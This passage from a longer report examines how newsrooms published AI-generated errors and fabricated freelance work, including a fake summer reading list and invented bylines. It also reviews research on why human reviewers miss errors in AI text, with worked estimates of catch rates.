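Publishers have a reasonable argument for not checking some text. Checking a summary properly can take most of the time the software saves, as with The Daily Beast's cheats, and nobody could review a different podcast for every listener. Readers may be better off with an imperfect service than with none if the likely errors are minor, a label warns about them, and staff fix them quickly.

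The risk of publishing text unread depends at least as much on its subject as on its format. These outlets treated summaries, notes beside columns and audio digests as low-risk because of their format. But a summary of a murder trial can libel somebody as easily as the full report, and a note of alternative views is harmless beside a restaurant review but not beside a column on the Klan. An invented quotation is a serious error in any format, so the Post's podcasts were not low-risk once they quoted people.

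Labels did little in these cases. Quartz's disclaimer warned of errors but didn't help anyone see that the explanation about the astronauts was one of them. The Post's advice was more useful in principle because it told listeners where to look, but it mainly left them to do the checking that the outlet had decided not to do. People playing a podcast on the way to work can't easily compare it with several articles, and if they're willing to read the articles, they have little need of the podcast.

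Quick correction worked best at the Los Angeles Times, where everyone could see the same note and a reporter at another paper spotted it almost immediately. The Times could then remove it for all readers, but that could not undo the cancelled subscriptions, and a less inflammatory mistake might have stayed up for months. Speed matters more at Bloomberg because some of its readers trade on the news. A correction at noon doesn't help an investor who bought shares at ten because of a wrong summary.

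Mistakes are much harder to discover in personalised audio. Telenor was able to read the Norwegian agency NTB's story and alert it to the fictitious security director. A politician misquoted in one subscriber's podcast will probably never hear it, and neither will rival reporters or the Post journalist who wrote the original article. The only likely listener is the subscriber, who knows the least about what the source said. A low number of complaints would therefore be weak evidence that the Post's podcasts are accurate.

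Testing before launch is a better substitute for reading each item. If checkers compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with their articles and find no errors, the publisher can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. (When no errors are found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number tested.) At 100 summaries a day, that would still allow up to one faulty summary a day on average. A publisher might accept that for weather and parking restrictions but not for court reports. It would need to retest whenever it changed the software or the kind of story, because accuracy on earnings updates shows little about accuracy on space news.

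A test like this protects readers only if a bad result can stop the launch. The Post went ahead even though at least two-thirds of its scripts failed in every round, so more testing would not have helped unless someone had the authority to stop the launch.

Some of the text also didn't need to be published quickly. Arellano's column was already about a week old when the Los Angeles Times launched Insights. The paper could have had an editor read each note before it appeared on a new column, and added notes to older columns as time allowed.

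## Bought-in sections and unknown freelancers

The Washington Post knew that no editor would hear its personalised podcasts before listeners did. But outlets that buy finished pages from another company, or take an article from a writer they have never met, usually assume that somebody has checked the work. In May 2025, two large American newspapers made this assumption and published a summer guide that recommended ten books that do not exist.

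### The summer reading list

The guide, "Heat Index", ran to more than 50 pages and came with The Philadelphia Inquirer on 15 May and the Chicago Sun-Times on 18 May. Its summer reading list had 15 books. Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, confirmed that ten of the titles and descriptions were false, in an apology quoted in Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*. The list was plausible because the authors were real. It credited Andy Weir with *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller about a programmer who discovers a conscious AI, and Isabel Allende with a climate novel called *Tidewater*. The five real books came last. None was new, as CBS News pointed out, and one dated from 1954.

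"Heat Index" was bought-in content, meaning pages that an outlet licenses from another company instead of producing itself. The seller was King Features, a unit of the publisher Hearst that distributes comics, columns and advice features. King got the material from Marco Buscaglia, a Chicago freelancer. Buscaglia, King or staff at either newspaper could have looked up the titles.

Buscaglia was in the best position to check the titles, because only he knew that they had come from a chatbot. He admitted to Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, that he had asked ChatGPT for recommendations and had not checked them. Searching for 15 titles takes perhaps 15 minutes. He did his freelance work late at night, after a day job, and had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. For a writer who hopes to make $30 an hour, 15 minutes of searching is worth $7.50, half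 the fee for such an article. King may have paid him more than that, though, and he had enough time to check. He assembled the package in February, three months before it ran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025).

King Features presumably had much of that time too. Buscaglia said he sent in his first draft, and King apparently accepted it without substantive changes. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, reports that it was not clear who at King was responsible for editing it. King blamed Buscaglia for using AI without disclosing it, in breach of a strict ban. But an editor can check whether the books on a list exist without knowing how the writer made it. The ban may even have done some harm, if people at King thought it was enough to prevent AI errors.

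Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* explains that the Sun-Times circulation department bought the section to save money and trusted King to edit it to the paper's own standard. The journalists who might have recognised a false title never saw the section. Victor Lim, a spokesman for the paper's owner, said the paper had not historically reviewed King's inserts. "We falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this," he said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. Bell had approved the arrangement after becoming chief executive in September 2024, without looking into it closely. Telander's *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism* quotes her reasoning: "Let's not sacrifice any revenue."

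The Inquirer's newsroom, which worked under the paper's rule against using AI to produce content, had no part in "Heat Index" either. Both papers still printed their names on the cover, so readers had good reason to think that the papers' own editors had checked the section.

The long relationship with King probably did a lot to discourage checking. The Inquirer's publisher, Lisa Hughes, said the paper had bought comics, puzzles and other material from King for more than 40 years. Comic strips need hardly any fact-checking, so decades of good ones are weak evidence that a supplier will check a reading list.

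Trusting a supplier can be a sensible decision based on a bad estimate. Suppose a paper pays $200 to have an editor check a section, and printing a seriously faulty one costs $20,000 in lost subscribers and staff time. A manager who thinks one section in 200 is faulty expects to lose $100 by skipping the check, so skipping it looks right. But if the supplier isn't checking either, and the true figure is one in 20, the expected loss is $1,000, far more than the check costs. The manager can find out which figure is closer only by checking a few sections. King faced much the same choice with its freelancer.

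Dan Sinker, a Chicago writer whom Belshaw quotes, is harsher. He thinks that nobody cared, from the writer to the sales staff, and that readers didn't care either, because it took two days for anyone to notice. Bell's quick approval gives some support to his view of the staff. He is less fair to the readers, since one of them spotted the fake titles with only the printed page and some knowledge of books. By Ragan's account, a book blogger called Tina TBR posted a photo of the list on the Monday evening, the day after the Sun-Times printed it, and noted that many of the titles were fake.

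Telander, a former Sun-Times columnist, blames staff cuts. Almost one in five employees had just left, which may help explain why the paper was buying pages from outside. But by Lim's account, the paper had never checked King's inserts, even before the cuts.

Some of the other errors in "Heat Index" would have taken longer to find. An article on hammocks quoted Mark Ellison, whom it described as a manager at Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Beres and Warzel found that Ellison runs a forest therapy company in the region, has never worked for the park service and never spoke to Buscaglia. Like the researcher named in Berlingske's article, Ellison is a real person, so a quick search might only have reassured an editor.

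### Sports Illustrated and AdVon

A supplier's assurances had already embarrassed Sports Illustrated. In November 2023 Futurism reported that the magazine's website had published product reviews credited to people who did not exist. Tobitt recounts that one reviewer, described in his biography as having "spent much of his life outdoors", had a photograph that was for sale on a website of AI-generated headshots.

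Arena Group, the magazine's publisher, replied that it had licensed the reviews from AdVon Commerce. It ended the partnership and conceded that AdVon had writers use pen names in some articles to protect their privacy, so the false identities are well established. Privacy does not explain them well, because a writer can use a pen name without an artificial face or a made-up biography about loving the outdoors.

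Whether AI wrote the reviews is still disputed. Two people told Futurism that AI had produced the content. AdVon assured Arena that humans had written and edited all of the articles in question, and that it ran software to detect AI text. Arena said that it continually monitored its partners, but its statement relied on AdVon's word about who had written the articles. Drafts with their editing history, or payment records for the people behind the pen names, could have settled the matter. Wired discovered two years later that a clean result from an AI detector does not prove that a human wrote the text.

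### Invented reporters

Arena knew which company it was dealing with, but an editor who commissions an unknown freelancer by email may not know who the freelancer really is.

In 2025, Wired withdrew an article as an AI fabrication. Published under the name Margaux Blanchard, it described couples who married inside games such as Minecraft and quoted Jessica Hu, a 34-year-old wedding officiant in Chicago who does not appear to exist. At least six outlets published Blanchard's work. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, found no record of such a journalist online, and most of the articles included people whom Tobitt could not trace.

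Wired said first-time contributors should generally get the fact-check and senior edit that this story did not receive. A fact-checker who followed the usual procedure would have asked for Hu's phone number. Without that check, the story spread further when Mashable and Fast Company followed it up. Mashable called it a "charming feature".

Business Insider ran two personal essays by Blanchard in April 2025, two days apart. One was about having a first child at 45. Personal essays are a good choice for an impostor because they may quote nobody else, so a fact-checker has no one to call to confirm that the writer is who they say they are.

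After Tobitt asked about Blanchard, Business Insider removed the essays and began looking for more. The Daily Beast counted at least 34 deleted articles under 13 other bylines, and Tobitt puts the total at 38. Not all of these are proven AI fakes. In a memo reproduced by Roush (2025), in *Business Insider EIC*, editor-in-chief Jamie Heller told staff that the extra removals were "due to concerns about the authors' identity or veracity". The Washington Post linked one of the other purported authors to someone using Blanchard's name, according to Slashdot's *Wired Retracts Article By 'AI Freelancer'*. It is not known who was behind the name. Tobitt (2025), in *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard*, reports that a pseudonymous hoaxer claimed responsibility, but advises strong scepticism.

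Several editors turned Blanchard down. Jacob Furedi of Dispatch, a British publication that publishes long reportage, received a pitch about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained on human remains. He could not find the town. Blanchard said that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and mentioned public records requests. When Furedi asked to see them, Blanchard replied but ignored the question.

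In *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, another editor told Tobitt anonymously that they had rejected a vague pitch and made up an example to show what the magazine wanted. Blanchard replied, promising to interview the made-up example. Both editors learned more by asking about things they could check outside the pitch than they could have from its prose.

Victoria Goldiee's case seems to have been different, because there was a person to talk to. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto magazine The Local, commissioned an article from her in autumn 2025. He wondered how someone in Toronto had written for publications in so many places, and how she had already done several of the interviews. A doctor she claimed to have interviewed denied it, as did people quoted in her earlier work. Hune-Brown eventually spoke to her by phone and suspected that every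 answer was a lie. The Guardian, the architecture magazine Dwell, the nonprofit Outrider and the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland took down articles by her.

Calling the people Goldiee quoted before publication would have worked better than calling Goldiee, since someone would have answered her phone and probably reassured those outlets. A professor who appeared in her Outrider article said she had not spoken to any reporter about the research in question. The evidence that Goldiee used AI is weaker, as it was with Sports Illustrated. Hune-Brown thought her emails had the stock phrasing of a chatbot and called the Guardian essay "a good ChatGPT piece". But the false interviews would be just as serious if she had written every word herself.

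### The trust cascade

Editors have long checked where a new writer has been published. The check is quick, and it used to be fairly good evidence that the writer was reliable, because somebody at each outlet had presumably dealt with them and been satisfied.

Daniel Robson, a self-described Canadian journalist specialising in extremism and crime, placed more than two dozen articles in Canadian outlets. In September 2026 the news site Türkiye Today reported that he was apparently invented. The site had become suspicious when he refused a video call after sending a pitch. Its managing editor, Ilker Sezer, noticed that Robson's articles tended to defend the Moroccan state and attack its critics.

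Les Perreaux, editor-in-chief of the Canadian magazine Policy Options, had accepted an article by Robson partly because the byline had already appeared elsewhere in Canada. Tobitt reports that Perreaux told readers this was "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". He also worried that his magazine's decision had led others to trust Robson.

The value of a list of bylines depends on whether each outlet checked the writer for itself. Suppose an outlet that checks new writers catches half of all impostors. If five outlets check independently, an impostor gets past all of them only about 3% of the time (0.5^5), so five bylines are strong evidence that the writer is genuine. If the first outlet checks and the other four rely on it, an impostor gets past all five half the time. An editor can't tell from the bylines which of these happened.

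The same thing helped Blanchard. An editor named Mike received an early pitch from her and asked for samples. She sent two academic papers with her name pasted over the real authors' names. He turned her down, but wrote that he "might have fallen for it" if he had seen her bylines in well-known publications. Those publications may not have done much checking, either. *Tech publications removing content from fake authors* (Roush, 2026) summarises a Press Gazette investigation of four more writers, whose work had appeared in outlets including Forbes, Entrepreneur and The Next Web. Press Gazette asked publications that had run their work to verify the writers' credentials, and none could.

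An impostor can also use a real journalist's name and record. In 2026 somebody pitched to several publications as Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist, and sold Science magazine an article about how heartbeats affect the brain. Looking up Williams's previous work would only have confirmed that she was well qualified. Science found out three months after publication, when its staff saw the real Williams's posts warning editors about the scam. Contacting Williams at an address the impostor had not supplied would have exposed the scam before Science commissioned the article. The website FinanceBuzz similarly accepted articles from somebody posing as the finance journalist Ruth Jackson-Kirby, with an email address that closely resembled hers.

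A publication may also skip checks because it trusts the organisation that supplied an article. OpenAI found that ChatGPT users in Iran had placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, under seven false bylines. One article ran in the Port St Joe Star, a Florida weekly. The paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, did not verify the author because he knew the sender, Peace Voice, a small think tank that regularly sends the paper columns. The Sun-Times had relied on King Features for the same reason.

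### Why editing did not expose them

Most of these writers went through some editing and handled it well. Blanchard responded to Wired's notes "promptly and amicably". The Ottawa Citizen, which published Robson three times, found him cordial, helpful and prompt. Perreaux said Robson's cooperation over nearly a month of extensive feedback had reassured Policy Options.

An editor's notes on a feature mostly ask for more or better text, which a chatbot can supply in seconds, while a reporter who has to go back to a source may need days. The anonymous magazine editor who had considered Blanchard's pitch also described another writer, who sent in a well-written article on a subject the editor knew. When the editor pointed out several things that could not be true, a new version of the 3,000-word article arrived within about three hours, far too quickly for anyone to have reported the story again.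 But speed alone is a weak clue, because honest freelancers who need the work also answer quickly.

Editing at Science may have hidden a clue that the writer was an impostor. The real Williams has seen the original draft and calls it "dry, clunky and badly written". The editors spent several rounds making it fit to publish, and by the end it read like something Williams could have written. One of them might have asked why an experienced science writer had sent in such poor work, but experienced writers do send in poor drafts, and fixing them is part of an editor's job.

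Calling the sources might not have exposed the impostor either. The impostor had emailed them too, so they would have confirmed that somebody named Caroline Williams had been in touch. Asking about each quotation might have worked better, because two had already appeared in other writers' stories. Science has not found any specific errors in the article, but removed it because of who had written it and those two quotations.

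Kevin Edwards, who edits opinion columns at the Mississippi Free Press, said that an AI-written column he published in April 2026 "didn't seem out of the ordinary". The column was about how the gig economy affects local communities, and language models have many competent, fairly similar columns on that subject to imitate.

### Caught by the invoice

Edwards became suspicious when the columnist sent an invoice in a different name. He went back over the emails and found that none of the social media links in the writer's signature worked. He tracked down an editor at a company named on the writer's résumé, who had dealt with the same person and realised in time that something was wrong. The headshot was also AI-generated. Edwards could have made these checks before publication, but nothing in the column had prompted him to.

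In the days after Wired published Blanchard's story, the writer could not give the magazine enough information to set up an account in its payments system, and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the story through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human. If Wired had stopped there, the article might have stayed up. After checking the details more closely and receiving more emails from the writer, the staff concluded that the story was made up.

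Paying someone usually requires a legal name and a bank account, which are harder to invent than a biography. In both newsrooms, the editors did not ask for proof of identity, and the writer had to provide it for payment only after the article was published.

But this safeguard is unreliable. Science paid the false Williams £1,000 and is trying to get it back. Naked Politics, a British site for young people, paid Blanchard £75. The Ottawa Citizen did not pay Robson for his opinion pieces, so it seems to have had no payment details to check. An impostor who wants to influence readers can work for nothing, and an editor with no budget may welcome the offer.

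### The price of suspicion

Thorough checks are expensive relative to what many outlets pay for an article. If an editor's time costs £25 an hour, three hours spent confirming a writer's identity and calling the interviewees would double the cost of a £75 piece. The same work would add only a few per cent to the cost of one of Wired's long features, for which fees start at about $2,500. Checks therefore add proportionally more to small outlets' costs, and Banseka Kayembe, who runs Naked Politics, said limited resources made checking increasingly hard.

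The number of pitches makes this worse. City AM's *Mass hallucinations* quotes a desk head at a British tabloid who said AI pitches arrive in "a blizzard". Good freelance reporting has also become scarcer as budgets have shrunk. The anonymous magazine editor told Tobitt that it is easy to give a writer the benefit of the doubt when an exciting, closely tailored pitch does arrive.

Editors can look for warning signs, but many of these also fit inexperienced writers. The Grind, a Toronto magazine, delayed an issue in June 2025 after its editors concluded that AI had probably written seven of the articles they had commissioned. The signs included American spelling, vague writing, and an eloquent pitch followed by awkward emails. A newcomer who writes English as a second language might also send such a pitch, with a friend's help, and then answer emails alone. The fake phone numbers that some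 of the writers then supplied for their sources are much stronger evidence. Lou Covey, the chief editor of Cyber Protection Magazine, finds AI copy "completely indistinguishable" from mediocre human writing, and meant that editors can reject either. That is reasonable for a finished article but hard on beginners whose work would improve with help.

Even an editor with a fairly accurate instinct for fakes will turn away honest writers. Suppose an editor gets 100 promising pitches from strangers, 20 of them fake, and rejects 80% of the fakes but also 10% of the honest writers. The editor then rejects 16 fakes and eight honest writers, so a third of the people turned away have done nothing wrong, and four fakes still get through.

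Using only writers the editors already know is safer, but this policy hurts newcomers most. The Local already had dependable contributors, but it made open calls for pitches to find new voices, and one of those calls led to Goldiee. Edwards, who has pulled three more planned columns after noticing similar signs, said it was "unfortunate" that he now had to treat new writers with so much suspicion. The Ottawa Citizen has gone further and requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person, which an honest writer without the time or money to travel may be unable to do.

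Established writers can lose work as well. At least six publications received pitches from the fake Caroline Williams within a few months. The real Williams wrote that if she had pitched to Science after its editors had struggled with that clunky draft, they would understandably have said "Hell no!"

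## How well people catch errors in AI text

Newsroom scandals are a biased sample because hardly anyone outside the newsroom hears about the errors that editors catch before publication. To measure how often people catch errors, researchers need to know how many there were to find, which usually means planting them. Psychologists were doing this with other kinds of automation long before chatbots were widely available.

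### Attention and workload

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on people who work with automated systems and decision aids. In a typical study of complacency, volunteers in a simulated cockpit steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system monitors the engine gauges. The system sometimes misses a fault, and the researchers count how many of the missed faults the volunteers notice.

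People became complacent when they had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did much better. On this account, complacency comes more from where people look than from laziness. People with limited attention give it to the manual tasks, which is sensible as long as the automation works. Both experts and beginners became complacent, and simple practice did not eliminate the problem.

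The review reached similar conclusions about automation bias. It affected beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. This is discouraging for newsrooms because many AI guidelines amount to an instruction to check the output, and many newsrooms rely on a second reader to catch what the first one misses.

An editor can study an article for as long as necessary, whereas a volunteer monitoring gauges can miss a fault by looking away at the wrong moment. But a volunteer who looks at the right gauge will see the fault, while an editor can't tell that a quotation is invented just by reading it, however carefully.

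Expert readers also let through errors that they could easily have checked. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about institutions that must review AI output, cites an estimate for two computer science conferences held in 2025. About one in twenty accepted papers contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. Looking up a reference takes about a minute, but reviewers have a whole paper to judge and find other parts of the work more interesting.

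Naito also cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. With less time, they search less, grant more patents, and grant ones that are less likely to be valid, even though they are experienced and their employer has just judged them to be good at the job.

### Do better models hide their errors better?

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search mock X-ray images of luggage for objects, and varied how often the objects appeared. When the objects were rarer, volunteers spent less time searching and were more likely to miss one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cover Story*. A later paper, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, reports that untrained searchers can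 miss 40% or more of their targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff thinks that players adjusted their search to how often each item turned up. Editors may do the same, becoming very good at catching the clumsy phrases they fix every day but missing an invented professor who turns up once a year.

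If these results carry over to text, reviewers are more likely to miss any given error when the model is more accurate. Naito argues this explicitly.

The game's figures give a rough idea of when this would cancel out the model's improvement. Suppose an editor misses 8% of errors when they are fairly common and 73% when they are very rare. The miss rate rises about ninefold, so the paper would publish fewer errors only if the model's error rate fell by a larger factor. If the model improved from one error per 100 items to one per 700, the number of published errors per 100,000 items would rise from 80 to about 104. At one error per 2,000 items, the model would make only 50 errors per 100,000, so the paper would publish fewer than before even if the editor caught none of them.

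The harm from complacency is therefore limited. If the editor caught only half of the errors before, a model that makes less than half as many will lead to fewer published errors even if the editor stops checking. The risk is greatest where editors used to catch nearly all errors and the model has become only somewhat better. These numbers come from a game and are not a sound basis for forecasting errors at a newspaper.

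Naito points out that institutions mainly respond to errors they detect, so a newsroom may also struggle to notice that its checking has got worse. Suppose editors receive 100 faulty drafts a month and catch 90. The newsroom logs those 90 and publishes the other ten. If the editors become complacent and catch only 50, the newsroom publishes five times as many faulty drafts but logs far fewer. A manager who reads the log could easily conclude that the software has improved.

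Researchers do not fully agree on why people miss rare things. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses are hasty responses. People get used to answering "nothing there", answer too fast, and can often correct the mistake if the experiment lets them. An editor who skims past a transposed number might therefore catch it on a second look, but a second look wouldn't reveal an error that can only be found by checking a recording the editor never had.

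Attempts to fix the problem have mostly failed. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Detection improved only when the group mixed in short bursts of frequent targets and told people how they had done, but this also made people report more targets that were not there. The newsroom equivalent would be planting errors in drafts and telling editors which ones they had missed. Editors would then also spend more time querying genuine quotations.

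### A measured catch rate

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, planted errors in AI-generated text and tested what helps people find them. They took three articles about wildlife conservation and had a language model extract five facts from each, such as where the study took place and what it found. Because the model got them all right, the researchers also had it write plausible false answers, which they edited to match the style of the true ones. For example, one false answer gave the location of a study done in Scotland as Alberta, Canada.

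The 162 participants, members of the American public recruited online, marked each answer as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the answers were false. One group could consult the full article, another saw three paragraphs that a search program had picked as most relevant, and the remaining group saw an explanation written by an AI.

Participants in all three groups judged between 81% and 86% of the answers correctly, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. But they accepted very different shares of the answers, and from these two figures it is possible to work out roughly how many false answers each group caught. If *a* is the share of true answers that people accepted and *b* the share of false ones, then

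accepted = 0.7a + 0.3b

judged correctly = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives b = (accepted − judged correctly + 0.3) / 0.6. For the group with AI explanations, b is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.6. This group therefore accepted about 60% of the false answers and caught about 40%.

| What participants could consult | Answers accepted | Judged correctly | False answers caught (calculated) | True answers rejected (calculated) | Seconds per correct judgment |
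|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% | 45.8 |
| Three retrieved passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 40% | 2% | 25.4 |

The AI explanations made people much worse at spotting false answers and somewhat better at accepting true ones, so their overall score barely changed. At a newspaper, the first effect would matter more, because an editor who accepts a false statement publishes it, while wrongly doubting a true one only wastes a few minutes. People who saw the AI explanations were also just as confident in their judgments as the others.

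The experiment put AI explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to false answers anyway. An AI told to look for errors would presumably do better. Still, the result is a fair warning to a journalist who asks a chatbot to explain why its own summary is right.

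Retrieved passages look like the best option in the table, since people with three paragraphs caught at least as many false answers as people with the whole article, and did so faster. This advantage may not extend to news summaries. When an answer was a list or a summary rather than a single fact, people were most accurate with the full article, although its lead over the passages could have been chance. Three paragraphs can confirm where a study took place but may leave out a qualification that changes what it found.

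In other ways the task was easier than a newsroom's. The source was one click away, participants had nothing else to do, and the researchers excluded people who did not appear to have used the material. False answers were also common, at three in ten. Even so, people who had the entire article missed about a quarter of the false answers. Professional journalists might do better because they have more skill and far more to lose, but they would also be looking for much rarer errors.

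### What people say they do

Most people say they check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council, an American public service advertising non-profit. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did.

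People meant different things by checking. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, and some of the rest may have done so without mentioning it. Others read it for grammar and tone. About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, which is how an intern at the Norwegian broadcaster TV2 checked its election quiz. Kelley and colleagues warn that checking this way can miss subtler errors.

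One respondent's employer required staff to check every response, but the respondent checked only some of them, saying, "I will use another tool to check the responses that seem suspect." A newsroom that surveyed its journalists about compliance with its AI rules would probably count someone who did this as compliant.

Those who didn't check were often candid about it. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Others checked at first but stopped once they trusted the tool. Psychologists describe this as complacency, though to the users it evidently feels like learning from experience.

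The survey covered the general public, many of whom use AI for entertainment, where an error does no harm. Journalists probably check more, but what they say about their checking can also differ from what they do. In the Australian experiment, the participants who had AI explanations could all fairly have said that they checked, yet they accepted most of the false answers.

### A student newsroom

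*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) is a 14-week study of a small news team at a university. Five student journalists used a tool built on the language model GPT-4 to turn web articles into short TikTok scripts, which they then acted out. In one, a student played both a school district and a teachers' union. A faculty member on the research team acted as editor and published 16 of the students' 26 videos.

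In the first versions of these videos, the editor found 15 major faults, which meant reshooting the whole video, and 19 minor ones, which meant reshooting part of it. She attributed 11 of the major faults and 15 of the minor ones to the AI. The students had spoken the faulty lines aloud to a camera, so they had not simply overlooked them. The lines included "a comedy of wonders" and "a little bird told me", an odd way to attribute information in a news report. Students typically said "I guess it seemed OK" when asked why they had kept such phrases.

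The figures don't show that the AI made the videos worse. Students used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos (77%), and the AI accounted for 26 of the 34 faults (76%). The editor also attributed false information to the AI in any script it had drafted, even if a student had edited the script afterwards. Still, trained people accepted lines they would be unlikely to write themselves.

Two professional television journalists, who made three videos each in 2024, also let AI errors through. Four of their six major faults and five of their eight minor ones came from the AI. One journalist filmed a line about "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Wang and colleagues suggest that the journalists, who knew news but not TikTok, treated the AI as the expert on the format.

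The students caught many problems before the editor saw anything. They said they rewrote about half of each script. They also dealt with all three of the AI's worst suggestions, including one that they play pregnant Black women in a video about birth services. People seem to have been much more alert to possible offence than to meaningless sentences.

The study does not show what share of faults the editor caught, because it counted only those she found. Most of her objections were about tone, length or clarity. The most common major fault was a script so positive that the story felt like an advertisement. A few objections concerned facts, mainly ones that were missing or unclear. An editor can see all of these faults in the video, so the study provides much evidence about editing but very little about verification.

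A second editor working separately would have made it possible to estimate the first editor's catch rate without planting errors. If the second editor found 20 errors and the first had found 15 of those, that rate would be about 75%. The estimate would be too high if some errors were obvious and others subtle, because both editors would find the obvious ones and miss the rest.

Repeated feedback seems to have helped. Every student's first video needed a complete reshoot, but two of the five eventually made videos that needed no changes, and both professionals did so by their third. This can be consistent with the older finding that practice doesn't cure complacency, because the editor told people each time what they had missed. However, only seven people took part, the model they used is now several generations old, and one student still needed a full reshoot on the fifth video. Newer models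 probably make fewer errors that are obvious when heard, which leaves the errors that people can catch only by checking a source.

### What newspapers actually published

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, studied finished articles instead of the people checking them. They ran an AI detector called Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. It flagged 9.1% of the articles, labelling a little over half of those as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing.

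Smaller papers used AI more. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a print circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, it flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces but only 0.71% of news articles from the same months. Many of the flagged opinion pieces came from politicians, executives and scientists, so opinion editors, like magazine editors working with unknown freelancers, can't see how the writer worked. Readers know even less, because only seven of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers read, each from a different newspaper, disclosed the use of AI.

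The researchers then checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one false claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and in five of the others.

These findings depend on the labels assigned by the detector, Pangram. To see how often it wrongly flags human writing as AI, the researchers ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, nearly all of them before ChatGPT existed. It flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false alarms. The true number could be higher, because polished columns in national papers aren't much like local weather reports. A rival detector, GPTZero, gave the same label to 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had labeled human, but to only 392 of 500 it had labeled AI. Pangram's maker, which has an obvious interest in the tool's reliability,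 also took part in the study.

Mistaken labels probably make the gap between 41 and five look smaller than it is, because human articles labeled as AI would tend to lower the 41 and AI articles labeled as human would raise the five. The detector will also miss cases like Ars Technica's, where AI apparently supplied only the quotations.

A more serious problem is that the AI-labelled and human-labelled articles may differ in other ways. AI-labelled articles come more often from small papers, which tend to have fewer editors, so some of their errors might have appeared even if a person had written the draft. Comparing AI-labelled and human-labelled articles from the same newsroom, on the same subjects, would show how much of the gap is due to the software.

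We also can't work out from the 41 in 100 figure how many errors reviewers caught, because nobody knows what the drafts looked like. If reviewers dropped no faulty drafts, it could be that 41% of drafts contained an error and reviewers caught none, or that 82% did and reviewers fixed half. Even if every draft was faulty, reviewers fixed only 59% of them, so the catch rate can't have been higher than that in this sample. For the human-labelled articles, the same reasoning allows anything from zero to 95%.

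Some of the errors suggest that the true figure for AI-labelled articles is towards the low end. An article about The Advocate-Messenger's history, published in the paper itself and labelled AI-generated by the detector, said that the paper comes out in print five days a week. It comes out twice a week, as anyone who worked there would have known. Catching other errors required checking a source. Most of the quotations in a Suncoast News article about a Board of Commissioners meeting did not match the transcript.

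### How often people get it wrong

Five faulty articles in 100 would be a very low rate for human journalism. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier surveyed people cited in local news and feature stories in 14 American newspapers. They reported errors in 61% of the stories.

The two studies counted different things, so they don't show that the human journalists of 2005 were worse than the AI of 2025. The people in a story know whether the reporter got their job title right and quoted them correctly. A researcher who checks an article against public records can't know most of that, and would miss a garbled quotation from a phone call. Maier's respondents could also complain that a story left something out or gave a point too much weight, which an outside checker might consider a matter of opinion. People who felt wronged may also have been more likely to fill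 in the form.

The gap between five and 61 therefore mostly reflects who did the checking and what they counted as an error. The count of 41 AI-labelled articles is probably too low, because the same researchers checked them with the same limited access to what people had really said. Only the comparison between 41 and five uses the same method for both kinds of article, but the newspapers were not matched.

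Researchers could repeat Maier's survey with AI-assisted and human-written articles from the same newspapers. The people named in the articles would judge both kinds by the same standard, and they would catch misquotations that no outside checker could. Researchers could also identify invented people from letters that were returned because the person did not exist.

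## How errors are found and corrected

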